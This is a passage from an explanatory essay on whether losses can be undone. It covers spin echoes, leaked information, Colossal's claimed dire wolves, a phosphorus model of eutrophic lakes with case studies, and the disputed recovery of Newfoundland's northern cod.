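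The reason is easiest to see if the second pulse turns the nuclei by 180 degrees, as in most modern explanations. MRI Questions, a teaching website, notes that Hahn used two 90-degree pulses, which also produce an echo. Suppose a nucleus circles faster than average by Δω. By time τ it is ahead by an angle of Δω·τ. The 180-degree pulse flips the whole fan of nuclei over like a pancake, so this nucleus is now behind by the same angle. It is still in the same field, so it keeps gaining at the same rate. At a later time t its lead is

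−Δω·τ + Δω·(t − τ) = Δω·(t − 2τ),

which is zero at t = 2τ whatever the value of Δω. The fast and slow nuclei all draw level at the same moment.

The owner of an encrypted file needs the key, but Hahn did not need to know where any nucleus was or how far ahead it had got. The information only had to survive in the angle each nucleus had reached and the field around it, because one pulse acted on all the nuclei.

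Even this record does not last, because neighbouring nuclei disturb one another, energy leaks into the liquid, and molecules drift to places where the field is different. Hahn called this a loss of "phase memory". Leaving drift aside, the echo's strength falls as e^(−2τ/T₂), where T₂ is the time constant for the other disturbances. If T₂ is a tenth of a second, an echo that arrives after 10 milliseconds keeps 90% of its full strength, while one that arrives after half a second keeps less than 1%. A second pulse cannot restore the lost strength, because the disturbances are random and do not repeat in reverse.

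### Why nobody can read a burned book

The basic laws that govern atoms allow motion in either direction, so a complete record of the ash, smoke, warm air and light from a burning book would in principle determine what was on its pages. The book may therefore seem recoverable, like a sample whose lost signal returns after the right pulse. Perhaps Maxwell's more capable being could read it.

But the echo depended on each nucleus gaining or losing at a steady rate, nearly independently of the others, so that one simple operation could reverse all the differences. In the hot air of a fire, by contrast, molecules collide billions of times a second, and each collision magnifies any error in reversing the one before. Anyone trying to run the smoke backwards would have to reverse its molecules' motions almost perfectly and also gather up everything they had touched.

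The light is even harder to recover. If the book burns outdoors on a clear night, some of the infrared light escapes into space, and an hour later it is more than a billion kilometres away, farther than Jupiter. Nothing sent after it can catch it. But an agent already waiting farther out could intercept it, so even this limit depends partly on where the agent is. Whether an agent can meet a deadline also depends partly on its location. Nobody on Earth could repair a probe 4.2 light years away within a year of its breaking down, but an engineer on board might.

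A physicist in 1940 might have said that the order in Hahn's silent sample was gone for good, so some caution is fair before saying the same of the smoke. But the speed of light is a firmer barrier than a lack of fine control. For any purpose people have today, the burned words are gone. Like the contents of an overwritten file, they can be recovered only if they also exist elsewhere, even just in the writer's memory.

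### Knowledge that has spread

A leaked secret is hard to contain because too many copies exist. Suppose a clinic emails a patient's diagnosis to the wrong people, and has a 99% chance of getting each of them to delete the message and say nothing. With one recipient, it will probably contain the leak. With 100 recipients, the chance that all of them comply is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and with 1,000 it is about 1 in 23,000. Meanwhile, the recipients may be making more copies. The clinic also cannot easily tell when it has finished, because failing to find more copies doesn't show that none remain.

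Disclosed information is a weaker example of a change that no agent can undo than lost information. Many ancient plays survive only as titles, so even widely known information can disappear, and a sufficiently ruthless agent might be able to erase some of it deliberately. Often nothing needs to be erased. The owner of a leaked password can make it worthless by changing it, whether an employee or an AI agent disclosed it, although a patient whose diagnosis has leaked cannot change the diagnosis.

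### The dire wolf

Extinction is a harder example because it can involve the loss of both information and something particular, and because a company says it has reversed one. In April 2025 Colossal Biosciences, a biotechnology company in Texas, announced that it had brought back dire wolves, large predators that died out in the Americas more than 10,000 years ago.

According to Colossal, its scientists read dire wolf genomes from a 13,000-year-old tooth and a 72,000-year-old ear bone. They chose 20 variants in 14 genes, which they linked to the animal's size, build, skull and pale coat, and edited them into grey wolf cells. They then cloned the edited cells, and domestic dogs serving as surrogates gave birth to three pups. They could not clone a dire wolf directly because no suitable tissue survives. The two species' genomes are about 99.5% identical, but a palaeogeneticist points out in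 Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'* that this still leaves about 12.2 million differences.

Specialists on the dog family at the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) replied eleven days after the announcement. The IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group's *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025) denies that the pups are dire wolves, or even proxies for them. The term *proxy* comes from the IUCN SSC's *Guiding Principles on Creating Proxies of Extinct Species for Conservation Benefit* (2016), where it means a substitute that represents the extinct form in some sense, such as its appearance, behaviour or ecology. The specialists saw no evidence that the pups differed from grey wolves in their observable traits, or that they resembled dire wolves. They also argued that nobody knows enough about how dire wolves looked and behaved. Without a description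 of the target state, people attempting a recovery cannot tell whether they have reached it.

Colossal has described its animals in different ways. Its chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, told an interviewer that they were "grey wolves with 20 edits" and that nobody can bring back anything identical to an extinct species. Shapiro (2016) had already written that an identical living copy might never be possible. Yet when Live Science asked, the company repeated that it had brought back the dire wolf. Its claim relies on defining species by appearance. The biologist Jerry Coyne objects that, by this standard, people could make a dire wolf by breeding a big, white dog (Coyne (2026), in *Colossal Biosciences continues to tout its faux “dire wolves”*).

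The company announced two more pups on 1 December 2026. Baer was born on 26 September and Ghost on 30 October (Kluger, 2026, *Two New Dire Wolf Puppies Boost Colossal Biosciences' Quest to Bring Back*). The company now has five animals, which come from only two grey wolves, both male, according to National Geographic's *What a New Litter of ‘Dire Wolves’ Reveals About the Future* (2026). One of the first three looks female but has no functional ovaries, so the five cannot breed among themselves. The company wants a captive population that can breed, ideally with DNA from 50 wolves, and does not plan to release any into the wild.

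### Whether a substitute counts

*Reconstructing traits, not restoring lineages* (Davinack and Daniels, 2026) argues that better editing would not solve the problem, because a species is a lineage, a chain of populations connected by descent, and extinction ends the chain. An edited grey wolf still descends from grey wolves, however closely it resembles another species. The paper distinguishes five things people might want to restore: the lineage, its genetic diversity, its traits, its ecological role, and the whole community of species around it. Of these, Colossal's animals have at most some of the traits.

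The argument seems right about descent, but it does not show that recovery depends on descent. Someone who wants a predator to keep deer off young trees may not care which lineage it comes from. The IUCN's 2016 principles state that no current method produces a faithful replica, and that the legitimate aim is a functional equivalent that can restore lost ecological processes. A substitute can therefore count as recovery if the goal is to restore a function and the substitute performs it. The five animals do not perform the dire wolf's function, because they live on a guarded reserve and the mammoths and giant ground sloths that dire wolves hunted are also gone.

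Frozen cells make the boundary less clear. The bucardo, a wild goat of the Pyrenees, died out in 2000, but scientists had kept living tissue. They used it to clone an animal that lived for a few minutes after birth, as *Resurrecting the Dead (Molecules)* recounts. Davinack and Daniels regard growth from preserved cells or embryos as closer to delayed reproduction than to trait engineering. If they are right, whether anyone can continue a lineage may depend on whether somebody froze a sample in time. *De-Extinction* (Novak, 2018) concludes that a species with no viable cells left cannot currently be resurrected and perhaps never will be.

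Without living cells, scientists have to work from fragments of DNA. Lin, Long and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the Christmas Island rat's genome they could recover from remains about 120 years old in *Mapping the Genomic Limits of De-Extinction in the Face of Ancient DNA*. They matched the fragments against the genome of the black rat, a living relative, and even in the best case 3.44% of that genome had no match. Decay was not the only cause, because about 4% of the black rat genome still had no match when they simulated undamaged DNA from the brown rat, another living species. Better methods might close part of the gap, but nobody could read a stretch of DNA that had decayed in every specimen.

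Even complete information may not be enough to reverse a loss when people value a particular individual. If a family's dog dies, a company may be able to clone it, but the clone will be a second dog with the same genes. Some philosophers would count a perfect copy, with all the original's memories, as the same dog. Others think that a dog's identity requires an unbroken life, in which case no agent could bring it back. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) distinguishes losses that matter because they are unique in this way from those that matter because they close off future options. Verbruggen's idea of substitutability rests on the same contrast between strict identity and function.

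### Two questions about a loss

Whether anyone can repair a loss depends partly on whether the information needed for restoration survives anywhere, and partly on whether people value the function of what was lost or the particular thing itself. What they value partly determines how much information they need. An ecologist who wants a predator to control deer does not need a dire wolf's genome, but a geneticist who wants the dire wolf's original genetic diversity needs many genomes, most of which have probably decayed.

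The questions work less well for leaked secrets, where the problem is not missing information, and they don't address whether a repair would need too much energy or arrive too late. The answers can also differ for people who have lost the same thing. For example, a copy of the Eiffel Tower would suit a visitor who only wants the view but not someone who values the original.

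## The means of repair: polluted lakes

People can often repair a lake that has turned green with algae. They generally know what the clear lake looked like, and they don't mind if the water in it is new. Whether they can get the clear lake back depends largely on their tools. Lakes are useful for studying this because there are many similar ones to compare and one nutrient, phosphorus, causes most of the damage.

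Phosphorus reaches lakes in sewage, industrial waste and soil that rain washes off fertilised fields. Algae usually run short of it, so extra phosphorus lets them multiply until the water is murky. Ecologists call this *eutrophication*. Some of these algal blooms are toxic, and the dead algae use up oxygen as they rot, which can suffocate fish.

Stephen Carpenter, a lake scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes in *Regime Shifts in Lakes* (2003) how algal growth sustains itself in deep lakes. In summer a warm layer of water floats on a cold one, which gets no fresh oxygen from the air. While the cold layer has oxygen, iron in the mud holds phosphorus in an insoluble form. But dead algae sink, and if enough rot at the bottom, the oxygen runs out. The iron then dissolves and releases its phosphorus, which may have entered the lake decades earlier. Some of this phosphorus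 mixes into the surface water and feeds more algae.

Shallow lakes mix all the way to the bottom, so they depend on a different feedback, which *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) explains. In a clear lake, plants cover the bottom. They hold the mud down, take up nutrients and shelter zooplankton, the tiny animals that eat algae. Murky water kills the plants by blocking their light. Without plants, waves and bottom-feeding fish stir up the mud, and fish eat the unsheltered zooplankton.

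### Irreversible by which method?

*Management of Eutrophication for Lakes Subject to Potentially Irreversible Change* (Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock, 1999) sorts polluted lakes into three classes. A *reversible* lake recovers immediately and in proportion when people reduce the phosphorus going into it. A *hysteretic* lake recovers only after an extreme, sustained reduction. An *irreversible* lake does not recover if people only reduce phosphorus input.

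The word "alone" matters because the classes describe how a lake responds to one method. Somebody with a different method may be able to recover an "irreversible" lake. This qualification is easy to omit. *Dynamics and Economics of Shallow Lakes* (2021), a survey of the research that followed, includes it when introducing the classes but later lists them just as reversible, irreversible and hysteresis.

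A short equation produces all three classes. Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, write it as

dP/dt = L − sP + rP²/(P² + m²).

Here P is the amount of phosphorus in the algae and L is the input from outside. The lake loses phosphorus at the rate s, through outflow, settling and uptake by other organisms. The last term is recycling from the mud, which is negligible when P is low, rises steeply as P approaches m, and levels off at a maximum of r. Setting x = P/m, a = L/r and b = sm/r, and rescaling time, gives

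dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²).

Here x is phosphorus, a is phosphorus input, and b measures how fast the lake loses phosphorus compared with how fast the mud can return it.

The lake is at rest when gains equal losses, that is, when a = bx − x²/(1 + x²). The curve of a against x has slope b − 2x/(1 + x²)², and the subtracted term is at most 3√3/8, or about 0.65. If b is larger than that, the curve always rises, so each input has exactly one resting level of phosphorus and the lake is reversible. If b is smaller, the curve rises, dips and rises again, so for some inputs the lake has both a clear resting state and a green one.

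Whether cutting input can end the green state depends on how low the dip goes. With no input at all, any resting point other than x = 0 must satisfy x/(1 + x²) = b, and the left side is never more than 0.5. For b between 0.5 and about 0.65, therefore, the green state disappears before input reaches zero, and the lake is hysteretic. For b below 0.5 the green state survives even when nothing flows in. (At exactly 0.5 it just survives.)

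A lake with b = 0.52 stays clear as input rises, until a passes about 0.074. Then x jumps from about 0.31 to about 1.4. The lake clears again only when a falls below about 0.020, so people have to cut input by nearly three quarters from the level at which x jumped. At b = 0.6, a cut of about 12% is enough.

### Three managers and one lake

Suppose b = 0.4, all input has stopped, and x = 2. The resting points are 0, 0.5 and 2. Between 0.5 and 2, recycling adds more phosphorus than the lake loses, so x climbs back to 2. Below 0.5, the losses are greater and x falls to zero, so 0.5 is the threshold.

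A sewage board that can only reduce input can do nothing more. The lake loses 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 units of phosphorus per unit of time and gets 0.8 back from the mud, so it stays green.

A lake association can also treat the mud with alum (aluminium sulfate), which binds phosphorus. That lowers r, the maximum rate of recycling, and so raises b. Lowering r by 27% takes b from 0.4 to 0.55, where the green state no longer exists and the lake starts to clear. It clears slowly because around x = 1 the lake loses 0.55 units and recycling returns 0.5. The fall from 2 to 0.5 takes about seven times as long as it would with no recycling. If the alum wears off after x falls below 0.5, the lake will still finish clearing.

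A water company can pump the lake through a treatment plant and remove phosphorus faster than the mud replaces it. If it gets x below 0.5, by removing just over three quarters of the phosphorus, it can switch off the pumps and the level will keep falling without them. If it runs out of money at 0.6, x rises all the way back to 2.

The same lake is irreversible for the sewage board but recoverable for the lake association and, if the budget is large enough, for the water company. "Irreversible" in the 1999 classification therefore means irreversible for agents in the sewage board's position.

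These repairs also need somebody to keep the input low. At b = 0.4 the clear state exists only while a is below about 0.042. If the surrounding farms go back to supplying 0.05, the lake will turn green again no matter how thoroughly the water company cleaned it. Even an input of 0.02 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.41, so the company would have to remove more phosphorus before it could stop.

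Sometimes no single party can reduce the input enough to clear a lake. Mäler and colleagues consider two identical communities that share a lake with b = 0.6, each weighing the profits of farming against the cost of dirty water. One possible outcome is a green lake in which neither community gains by changing its own behaviour. Total input is then 0.2108, or about 0.105 from each community, but the lake clears only if the total drops below 0.0898. If one community stopped polluting, the other's input would still keep the lake green. Together they could clear it by cutting the total 57%, and afterwards they could safely let the total rise to 0.1.

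The equation treats the mud as an endless source of phosphorus, which is a serious limitation. Carpenter later extended the model to track phosphorus in the soil, water and mud separately. If you add the water and mud equations in *Dynamics and Economics of Shallow Lakes*, the recycling terms cancel, because whatever leaves the mud enters the water. Only inflow, outflow and permanent burial remain, so with no inflow the total eventually falls to zero. In the extended model, even the sewage board can restore its lake if it can keep input at zero for long enough. The "irreversible" green state lasts as long as the store of phosphorus in the mud, which may be a few years or longer than anyone is willing to wait.

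### Shagawa and Mendota

Shagawa Lake in Minnesota received sewage from the town of Ely for nearly 80 years. In 1973 a new treatment plant cut the phosphorus going into the lake by more than 80%. According to *Regime Shifts in Lakes*, models predicted that the average concentration would fall from 51 to 12 milligrams per cubic metre, but it fell only to 29. Summer concentrations did not change, and severe blooms continued. The lake had still not recovered by 1991.

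By then the lake's water had replaced itself 24 times. In a fully mixed lake, three replacements should wash out about 95% of the excess phosphorus if the mud adds none, so leftover polluted water cannot explain the delay. Researchers traced the phosphorus to the mud, which released it whenever the bottom water ran out of oxygen.

Lake Washington, beside Seattle, had the same problem and received the same treatment, but the result was very different. The authorities diverted almost all the sewage between 1963 and 1967, and the water improved noticeably within a year of completion. By 1975 phosphorus had dropped from 70 to 16 milligrams per cubic metre, and people could see four metres down instead of one. The lake is 33 metres deep on average, and lakes with deep, cold, oxygen-rich water tend to respond well. The comparison is a useful check on the story of the three managers, who had different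 tools for the same lake. Here two towns used much the same tool, and the difference in results came mostly from the lakes.

The Timberjay's *Testing offers mostly good news for White Iron Chain* reports that Shagawa is still affected by the old discharge but that conditions continue to improve. This fits a slowly shrinking store of phosphorus better than a lake stuck permanently in a green state.

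Much of the phosphorus in Lake Mendota, Wisconsin, comes from farmland, which a sewage board does not control. More than a century of farming has loaded the surrounding soils with phosphorus, and rain keeps washing it into the lake. Carpenter concluded in 2005 that the lake might not recover for a thousand years, as reported in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium*. He wrote that this kind of eutrophication is not reversible without "substantial changes in soil management". Recovery would probably require much less erosion, lower phosphorus inputs, and new technology to remove phosphorus from over-enriched soil. Farmers could do a good deal about erosion and fertiliser, but nobody yet had the technology to remove the phosphorus already in the soil.

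More recently, Paul Hanson and colleagues modelled what would happen if people did reduce the inflow. Hanson says water clarity "improves right away" (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2024), but excessive algae and oxygen-starved dead zones could persist for decades or more than a century, even under the most aggressive reduction. The two estimates come from different models and can't be compared directly. Still, the difference between a century and a millennium seems a plausible measure of how much control over the land shortens the wait. The wait also depends on what people want from the lake, since the water would become clearer long before fish could live at the bottom.

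### Load cuts, fish and alum

Shagawa and Mendota are famous partly because they are hard to repair. *Lake responses to reduced nutrient loading* (Jeppesen, Søndergaard and colleagues, 2005) compared 35 lakes in Europe and North America that researchers had followed for an average of 16 years after phosphorus input fell. Summer phosphorus declined in all the deep lakes and in 76% of the shallow ones. For the first five to ten years, the water typically held more phosphorus than a standard formula predicted from the inflow, because the mud was releasing stored phosphorus. In most lakes, phosphorus reached a new, lower level after 10 to 15 years.

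Results varied widely between lakes. In Veluwemeer, a shallow Dutch lake where managers also removed some fish, summer phosphorus fell from 528 to 44 micrograms per litre over 25 years. In Florida's Lake Okeechobee, it rose from 69 to 101 over 20 years. The sample may not represent all lakes, since it includes only those with long records, and more than a third of the shallow ones are Danish. Still, the results suggest that a town that can only cut its sewage will often get a much cleaner lake if it can wait 15 years.

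People also want to restore clear water, not just lower phosphorus levels. Ibelings (2007) reports that phosphorus and algae fell substantially in most Dutch shallow lakes after a national policy of reducing nutrients began in 1980. Fish removal or flushing helped in many places, but the water often remained less clear than the declines in phosphorus and algae would suggest.

Changing the fish can be a quicker way to clear a shallow lake. Managers remove the fish that eat zooplankton, or add predators that eat those fish. More zooplankton then survive to eat the algae, light reaches the bottom and the plants return. If the lake has two stable states, this moves it from the murky state to the clear one, where it should stay without further help. The results can be dramatic at first, but the aquatic ecologist Thomas Davidson and colleagues, reviewing long-term monitoring, write that lakes where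 nutrients stayed high typically became murky again over five to ten years.

Alum acts on the mud instead. The settled material can keep binding phosphorus for more than 20 years, according to *Effects of Phosphorus Reduction on Water Quality*, which cites earlier studies by Welch and others. Its use is limited by acidity, because toxic forms of aluminium increase sharply in water with a pH below 6. In Minneapolis, managers used alum in a chain of city lakes along with wet ponds, better street sweeping and erosion control. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2015) credits the whole programme with helping to keep most of the lakes off the state's list of impaired waters. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the alum contributed.

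Who can use a method also depends on its cost. In a 1992 book from the National Academies Press, the US National Research Council described more than 25 ways to restore or improve lakes. It judged that cost limits chemical treatments to small and medium-sized lakes, but that biological methods might work cheaply even in large ones. A city may therefore be able to afford alum for a park pond but not for a lake the size of Okeechobee, even though the chemistry is the same.

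The limnologist Schindler (2012) takes the stricter view, in *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes*, that reducing phosphorus input is the only method with proven success. If Schindler is right, the lake association's alum and the water company's pumps are less impressive than they look in the model. The relapses after fish removal support this view. But the claim is about long-term success demonstrated in whole lakes, and a treatment that works for 20 years may be enough if people reduce the phosphorus input in the meantime.

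### Do lakes really have two stable states?

Shallow lakes have long been the standard example of an ecosystem with alternative stable states. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues challenged this with data on 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and North America, whose average depth was under three metres. They compared nutrients in the water with chlorophyll, a measure of algae, using nearly 3,000 summer averages.

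Lakes with similar nutrients can have very different amounts of algae in a single summer. This could mean that lakes have two states, or only that algae vary from year to year. To find out which, the team averaged each lake's records over as many as five years and ran the same analysis on simulated lakes. In the simulations with two states, averaging separated the lakes into two groups and did not improve the fit of a single line. In the simulations with one state, averaging cancelled out the year-to-year noise and improved the fit. The real lakes behaved like the one-state simulations. With five-year averages, nutrients explained more than 80% of the variation in algae, and there was no sign of two groups.

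*Major limnology paradigm questioned by new study* (2023) quotes co-author Daniel Graeber, who concludes that adding predatory fish cannot stabilise a shallow lake in the long term and that people have to keep reducing nutrients. A conference abstract by Davidson, Sayer and others adds evidence from the sediments of three shallow lakes, where plants disappeared only after decades of gradual biological change, with no clear sign of a sudden switch.

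Only 99 of the study's lakes had enough records for a five-year average, and only 27 of those were in the middle range of nutrients, where two states seem most likely. In its main simulations, the team also gave every lake the same pair of relationships between nutrients and algae. If real lakes switch at different nutrient levels, depending on their depth or their fish, the two groups could overlap and look like one. The results therefore seem to be stronger evidence against two states as a general rule than against two states in a particular lake.

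Other evidence is mixed. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (2023) examined nine long lake records and found that many accepted regime shifts were not critical transitions, the tipping between stable states that the theory describes. By contrast, Perleberg, Anderson and Streitz (2023), in *The recovery of a shallow lake within an agricultural landscape of Minnesota*, report that Lake Shaokatan "flipped" out of a murky phase after managers reduced its nutrients. A detailed ecosystem model in *Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes* (2015) has two stable states when phosphorus input is between 1.3 and 3.7 milligrams per square metre per day. But a model can show only that known processes could produce two stable states, and an abrupt recovery does not prove that a lake has them.

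*Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (2026) still calls shallow lakes the canonical tipping system. It cites lake sediments that record flickering between clear and murky water before a lasting change, and an experiment in which Carpenter and colleagues added predatory fish to a Wisconsin lake and saw its food web become more variable before shifting. Neither directly answers Davidson and colleagues, because neither tests whether a lake recovers along a different path from the one it took when it changed.

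If Davidson and colleagues are right, their work most clearly undermines the idea that fish or plants can keep a shallow lake clear while its nutrients stay high. Mäler and colleagues suggest that somebody could rescue an irreversible lake by changing b, for example by releasing a certain type of fish. On Davidson and colleagues' evidence, that would probably work for only a few years.

Davidson and colleagues' findings challenge the lake equation less than they may seem to. They found that algae follow the nutrients in the water, and Carpenter's version of the model already assumes this by treating phosphorus and algae as interchangeable. The model's two states come from the relation between phosphorus entering the lake and phosphorus in the water, which the mud affects. In Shagawa, algae could track phosphorus perfectly while the mud kept phosphorus high for decades after the sewage stopped.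 The study also covered lakes less than three metres deep, so it provides little evidence about the loss of oxygen at the bottom of Mendota, which has an average depth of nearly 13 metres.

Even if no lake had a second stable state, managers with different tools would still differ in what they could recover by a given date. A council that could only cut sewage could not clean up a typical lake in the Jeppesen study within five years, but one that could also dredge the mud or seal it with alum might. And if nutrients almost entirely determine a lake's long-term condition, whoever controls the surrounding farmland may be best able to recover it, even if they have no means of treating the lake itself.

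## The state to be recovered: collapsed fisheries

People who want to restore a fishery often disagree about how many fish would count as a recovery, whereas people who want to restore a green lake mostly agree that the water should be clear. Estimates of what a recovered fishery requires can differ by hundreds of thousands of tonnes. In 2026 the Canadian government announced that Newfoundland's northern cod were healthy for the first time since 1992. Conservationists replied, also correctly, that the same weight of fish would have counted as critically depleted a few years earlier.

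Northern cod live off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland and once supported one of the largest fisheries in the world. Catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968. They fell to 140,000 tonnes in 1978, then rose to about 240,000 for much of the 1980s, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Stock Assessment of Northern Cod (NAFO Divisions 2J3KL) in 2021* (2022). In the early 1990s the stock shrank by more than 90%. The government closed the commercial fishery in July 1992, intending to reopen it after two years (The Independent's *DFO ‘rolling the dice’ with cod fishery announcement, says scientist*). The closure lasted 32 years, although small inshore fisheries continued for most of that time. The government reopened the commercial fishery in 2024 and has since raised the quota from about 18,000 tonnes to 59,000.

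The latest figures come from Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). It estimates the spawning biomass, the total weight of fish old enough to breed, at 542,000 tonnes, with a 95% confidence interval of 423,000 to 696,000. The estimate is 2.3 times the stock's limit reference point, and the department gives a 70% probability that the stock is in the "healthy zone".

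### Critical, cautious and healthy

Canada's fisheries department sorts fish stocks into three zones. A stock below the *limit reference point* is in the critical zone, where the department considers it to be suffering serious harm and managers should keep catches as low as possible. A stock above the *upper stock reference* is in the healthy zone, where managers can allow more fishing. The cautious zone lies between them.

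For northern cod, both thresholds are fractions of B_MSY, the biomass at which a stock gives its *maximum sustainable yield*, the largest catch people can take year after year. In the simplest model, a stock of biomass B adds rB(1 − B/K) a year, where r is its growth rate when fish are few and K is the biomass it would reach without fishing. This surplus is largest when B is half of K, so B_MSY = K/2. The department's model is far more detailed, but the simple one shows how a food shortage can change B_MSY. If food becomes scarce and K falls by half, B_MSY also falls by half, and a stock whose biomass has not changed becomes twice as large relative to B_MSY.

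From 2010 the department set the limit at the average spawning biomass of the 1980s, the last time the stock had produced even medium numbers of young. In 2021 the stock was 411,000 tonnes, or 52% of the limit, which implies a limit of about 790,000 tonnes. Scientists then extended their model from 1983 back to 1954 and added surveys of young cod so they could estimate B_MSY. The department's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024) describes the new limit, which is 40% of B_MSY, or about 317,000 tonnes. Under this limit, the stock had been out of the critical zone since 2016. The framework states explicitly that the limit had come down and that the revised model's estimate of the stock was no higher.

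The limit has fallen further in each later assessment, including the department's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024) and *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025). Dividing each biomass by its published ratio gives the limit in tonnes. The last column compares the 2026 biomass with each limit.

| Source of the limit | Spawning biomass (thousand tonnes) | Biomass ÷ limit | Limit (thousand tonnes) | 2026 biomass ÷ this limit |
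|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 assessment | 411 | 0.52 | 790 | 0.69 |
| 2023 framework (for 2021) | 368 | 1.16 | 317 | 1.71 |
| 2024 assessment | 342 | 1.24 | 276 | 1.97 |
| 2025 assessment | 524 | 2.02 | 259 | 2.09 |
| 2026 assessment | 542 | 2.28 | 238 | 2.28 |

The healthy zone begins at 80% of B_MSY, which is twice the current limit. By the old limit, today's stock is still in the critical zone, at 69%. By the limit of 2023 it would be in the cautious zone, and only the two most recent limits make it healthy. (The 2024 assessment describes the old limit as roughly 40% higher than the new one, but the department's other figures make it about two and a half times as high.)

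These comparisons are approximate, because each limit comes from a slightly different model with its own biomass estimates, which can change greatly between assessments. The estimate for 2022 was 541,000 tonnes in the 2025 assessment and 284,000 tonnes in the 2026 assessment. Between the two assessments, scientists dropped recent data from tagged fish, which conflicted with the surveys and the reported catches.

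### Did the cod recover, or did the target move?

Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* (2026) argues that the healthy label reflects no meaningful increase in the amount of cod and comes largely from changes to the reference points. Oceana, a conservation charity, wants managers to rebuild the stock to abundance rather than treat the label as a reason for more fishing. The headline estimates support its argument, rising only from 524,000 tonnes in 2025 to 542,000 in 2026.

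But the 2026 assessment also re-estimated the stock in earlier years using a single method. By that method, the stock nearly doubled in four years, from 284,000 tonnes in 2022, and rose from 1.2 to 2.3 times the same limit. Oceana therefore seems right about the stock's exit from the critical zone, which did not reflect an increase in fish, but only partly right about its entry into the healthy zone. The department acknowledges that the stock's perceived status has tended to improve with each assessment by more than the change in biomass supports.

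The main reason is that estimates of B_MSY are very sensitive to how many fish die of natural causes. When scientists add years in which more cod starved, the model's estimate of B_MSY falls, and the limit falls with it. A lower limit makes sense if the target is meant to get the best sustainable catch from the ocean as it is now, which may not be able to feed a stock as large as that of the 1980s. It makes much less sense if the target is meant to undo the collapse, because worse conditions for cod then make the stock look closer to recovery. The 2024 assessment warned of this and advised watching for increases in natural mortality.

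George Rose, a fisheries scientist, raised a different objection in testimony published by openparliament.ca. Rose argued that if the stock's ability to reproduce had been unimpaired since 2016, at least one or two of the following years should have produced a historically average number of young, and none had. The department's model estimates newborn cod at about 80% of their numbers before the collapse, but Rose regards relying on newborns as unusual and largely untested. The 2021 assessment gives some support to this doubt. It estimated two-year-olds at only a quarter of their 1980s level, so many cod may hatch without surviving long enough to rebuild the fishery.

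The department bases its case on peer-reviewed science and on its forecasts. The Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) says that northern cod is now the world's largest spawning cod stock and that the higher quota balances conservation with economic opportunity. If people take about 64,000 tonnes a year in total, close to what the new rules allow, the assessment gives a 60% chance that the stock will still be healthy in 2029 and a 5% chance that it will be critical.

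The fishing union agrees that the cod are back. In FFAW-Unifor's *Northern Cod Assessment Shows Stock in Healthy Zone* (2026), Steve Ryan, who represents one of the fleets, reports landing more than 60,000 pounds of cod (about 27 tonnes) on a three-day trip. Crews see things that a survey can miss, but good catches are weaker evidence than they seem, because cod gather in dense groups and a boat that finds one can do well even when the stock is small.

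An inshore crew that wants a steady living might reasonably accept a target well below the stock of the 1960s, but someone who wants the old ecosystem back would not. Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod Fishery Recovery* puts the 2025 cod biomass at about half its level between 1954 and 1970 and a quarter of its level before fishing began. Some people might accept a substitute for the cod, but the shellfish that multiplied after the collapse did not make up for the lost weight of fish.

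It also matters who chooses the target. According to Oceans North's *New DFO definitions don't mean Northern cod population is healthy* (2025), the limit is based strictly on science, but managers set the upper reference and can take industry's needs into account. The upper reference they set in 2025 is 270,000 tonnes below the old limit, so the healthy zone now begins well inside the former critical zone. Industry had also called for a lower limit before the 2023 revision, according to the Newfoundland broadcaster VOCM. This doesn't show that the scientists gave in to pressure, and they had good reasons to use the longer record. But the department that has to recover the stock also decides what counts as recovered, so outsiders need to see the stock's tonnage as well as its official status.

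### What the managers could control

Scientists describe deaths in a fish stock with two rates, fishing mortality F and natural mortality M. A fraction e^(−(F + M)) of the fish survives each year. For northern cod aged five and over, F has been below 0.05 since 2004, so fishing alone would kill less than 5% of them a year. M has averaged 0.47 since 1995. At its peak of 2.5, around 1992 to 1994, natural mortality alone would have killed 92% of them in a year.

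With natural mortality (M) at 0.47 and fishing mortality (F) at 0.05, about 59% of these cod survive a year. A complete ban on fishing would raise that to 63%. If M fell to 0.26, its level in 2025, survival would rise to 73% even with fishing unchanged. Managers can ban fishing, but they have no reliable way to lower M. They had much more control before the collapse, when in most years fishing killed more of these cod than natural causes did.

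Much of the cod's natural mortality depends on capelin, a small fish that is their main prey. Capelin collapsed in 1991, during an extremely cold period, and have never returned to their earlier numbers. The 2024 assessment put them at about 10% of their level before the collapse and projected that they would stay there. It therefore gave the cod a 62% chance of declining by 2027 with no fishing at all, and a 42% chance of falling back into the critical zone. Doubling the catch raised those figures to 71% and 52%, so the managers' choice of quota within that range changed the odds by about ten percentage points.

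The cod stock then did better than forecast. The ocean stayed warm, capelin rose to nearly their highest level since the collapse, and natural mortality fell. The stock grew even though reported catches more than doubled, from 13,000 tonnes in 2023 to 28,000 in 2025. The closure probably still helped, because decades of light fishing had left more cod alive to benefit when conditions improved. But a minister who promised in 2024 to restore the stock by 2026 would have been relying largely on luck.

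Managers can also limit the capelin catch, and have held the quota at 14,533 tonnes. Oceans North (2026) supported lowering that quota. Culling harp seals, which some people blame for the slow recovery, would be a doubtful remedy. The department's research suggests that seals are not a major driver of the cod's total biomass, although their effect on young cod is less certain. Some of the "natural" mortality may also be unreported catch. If so, managers could reduce it through better monitoring and enforcement, and they have more control than the estimates imply.

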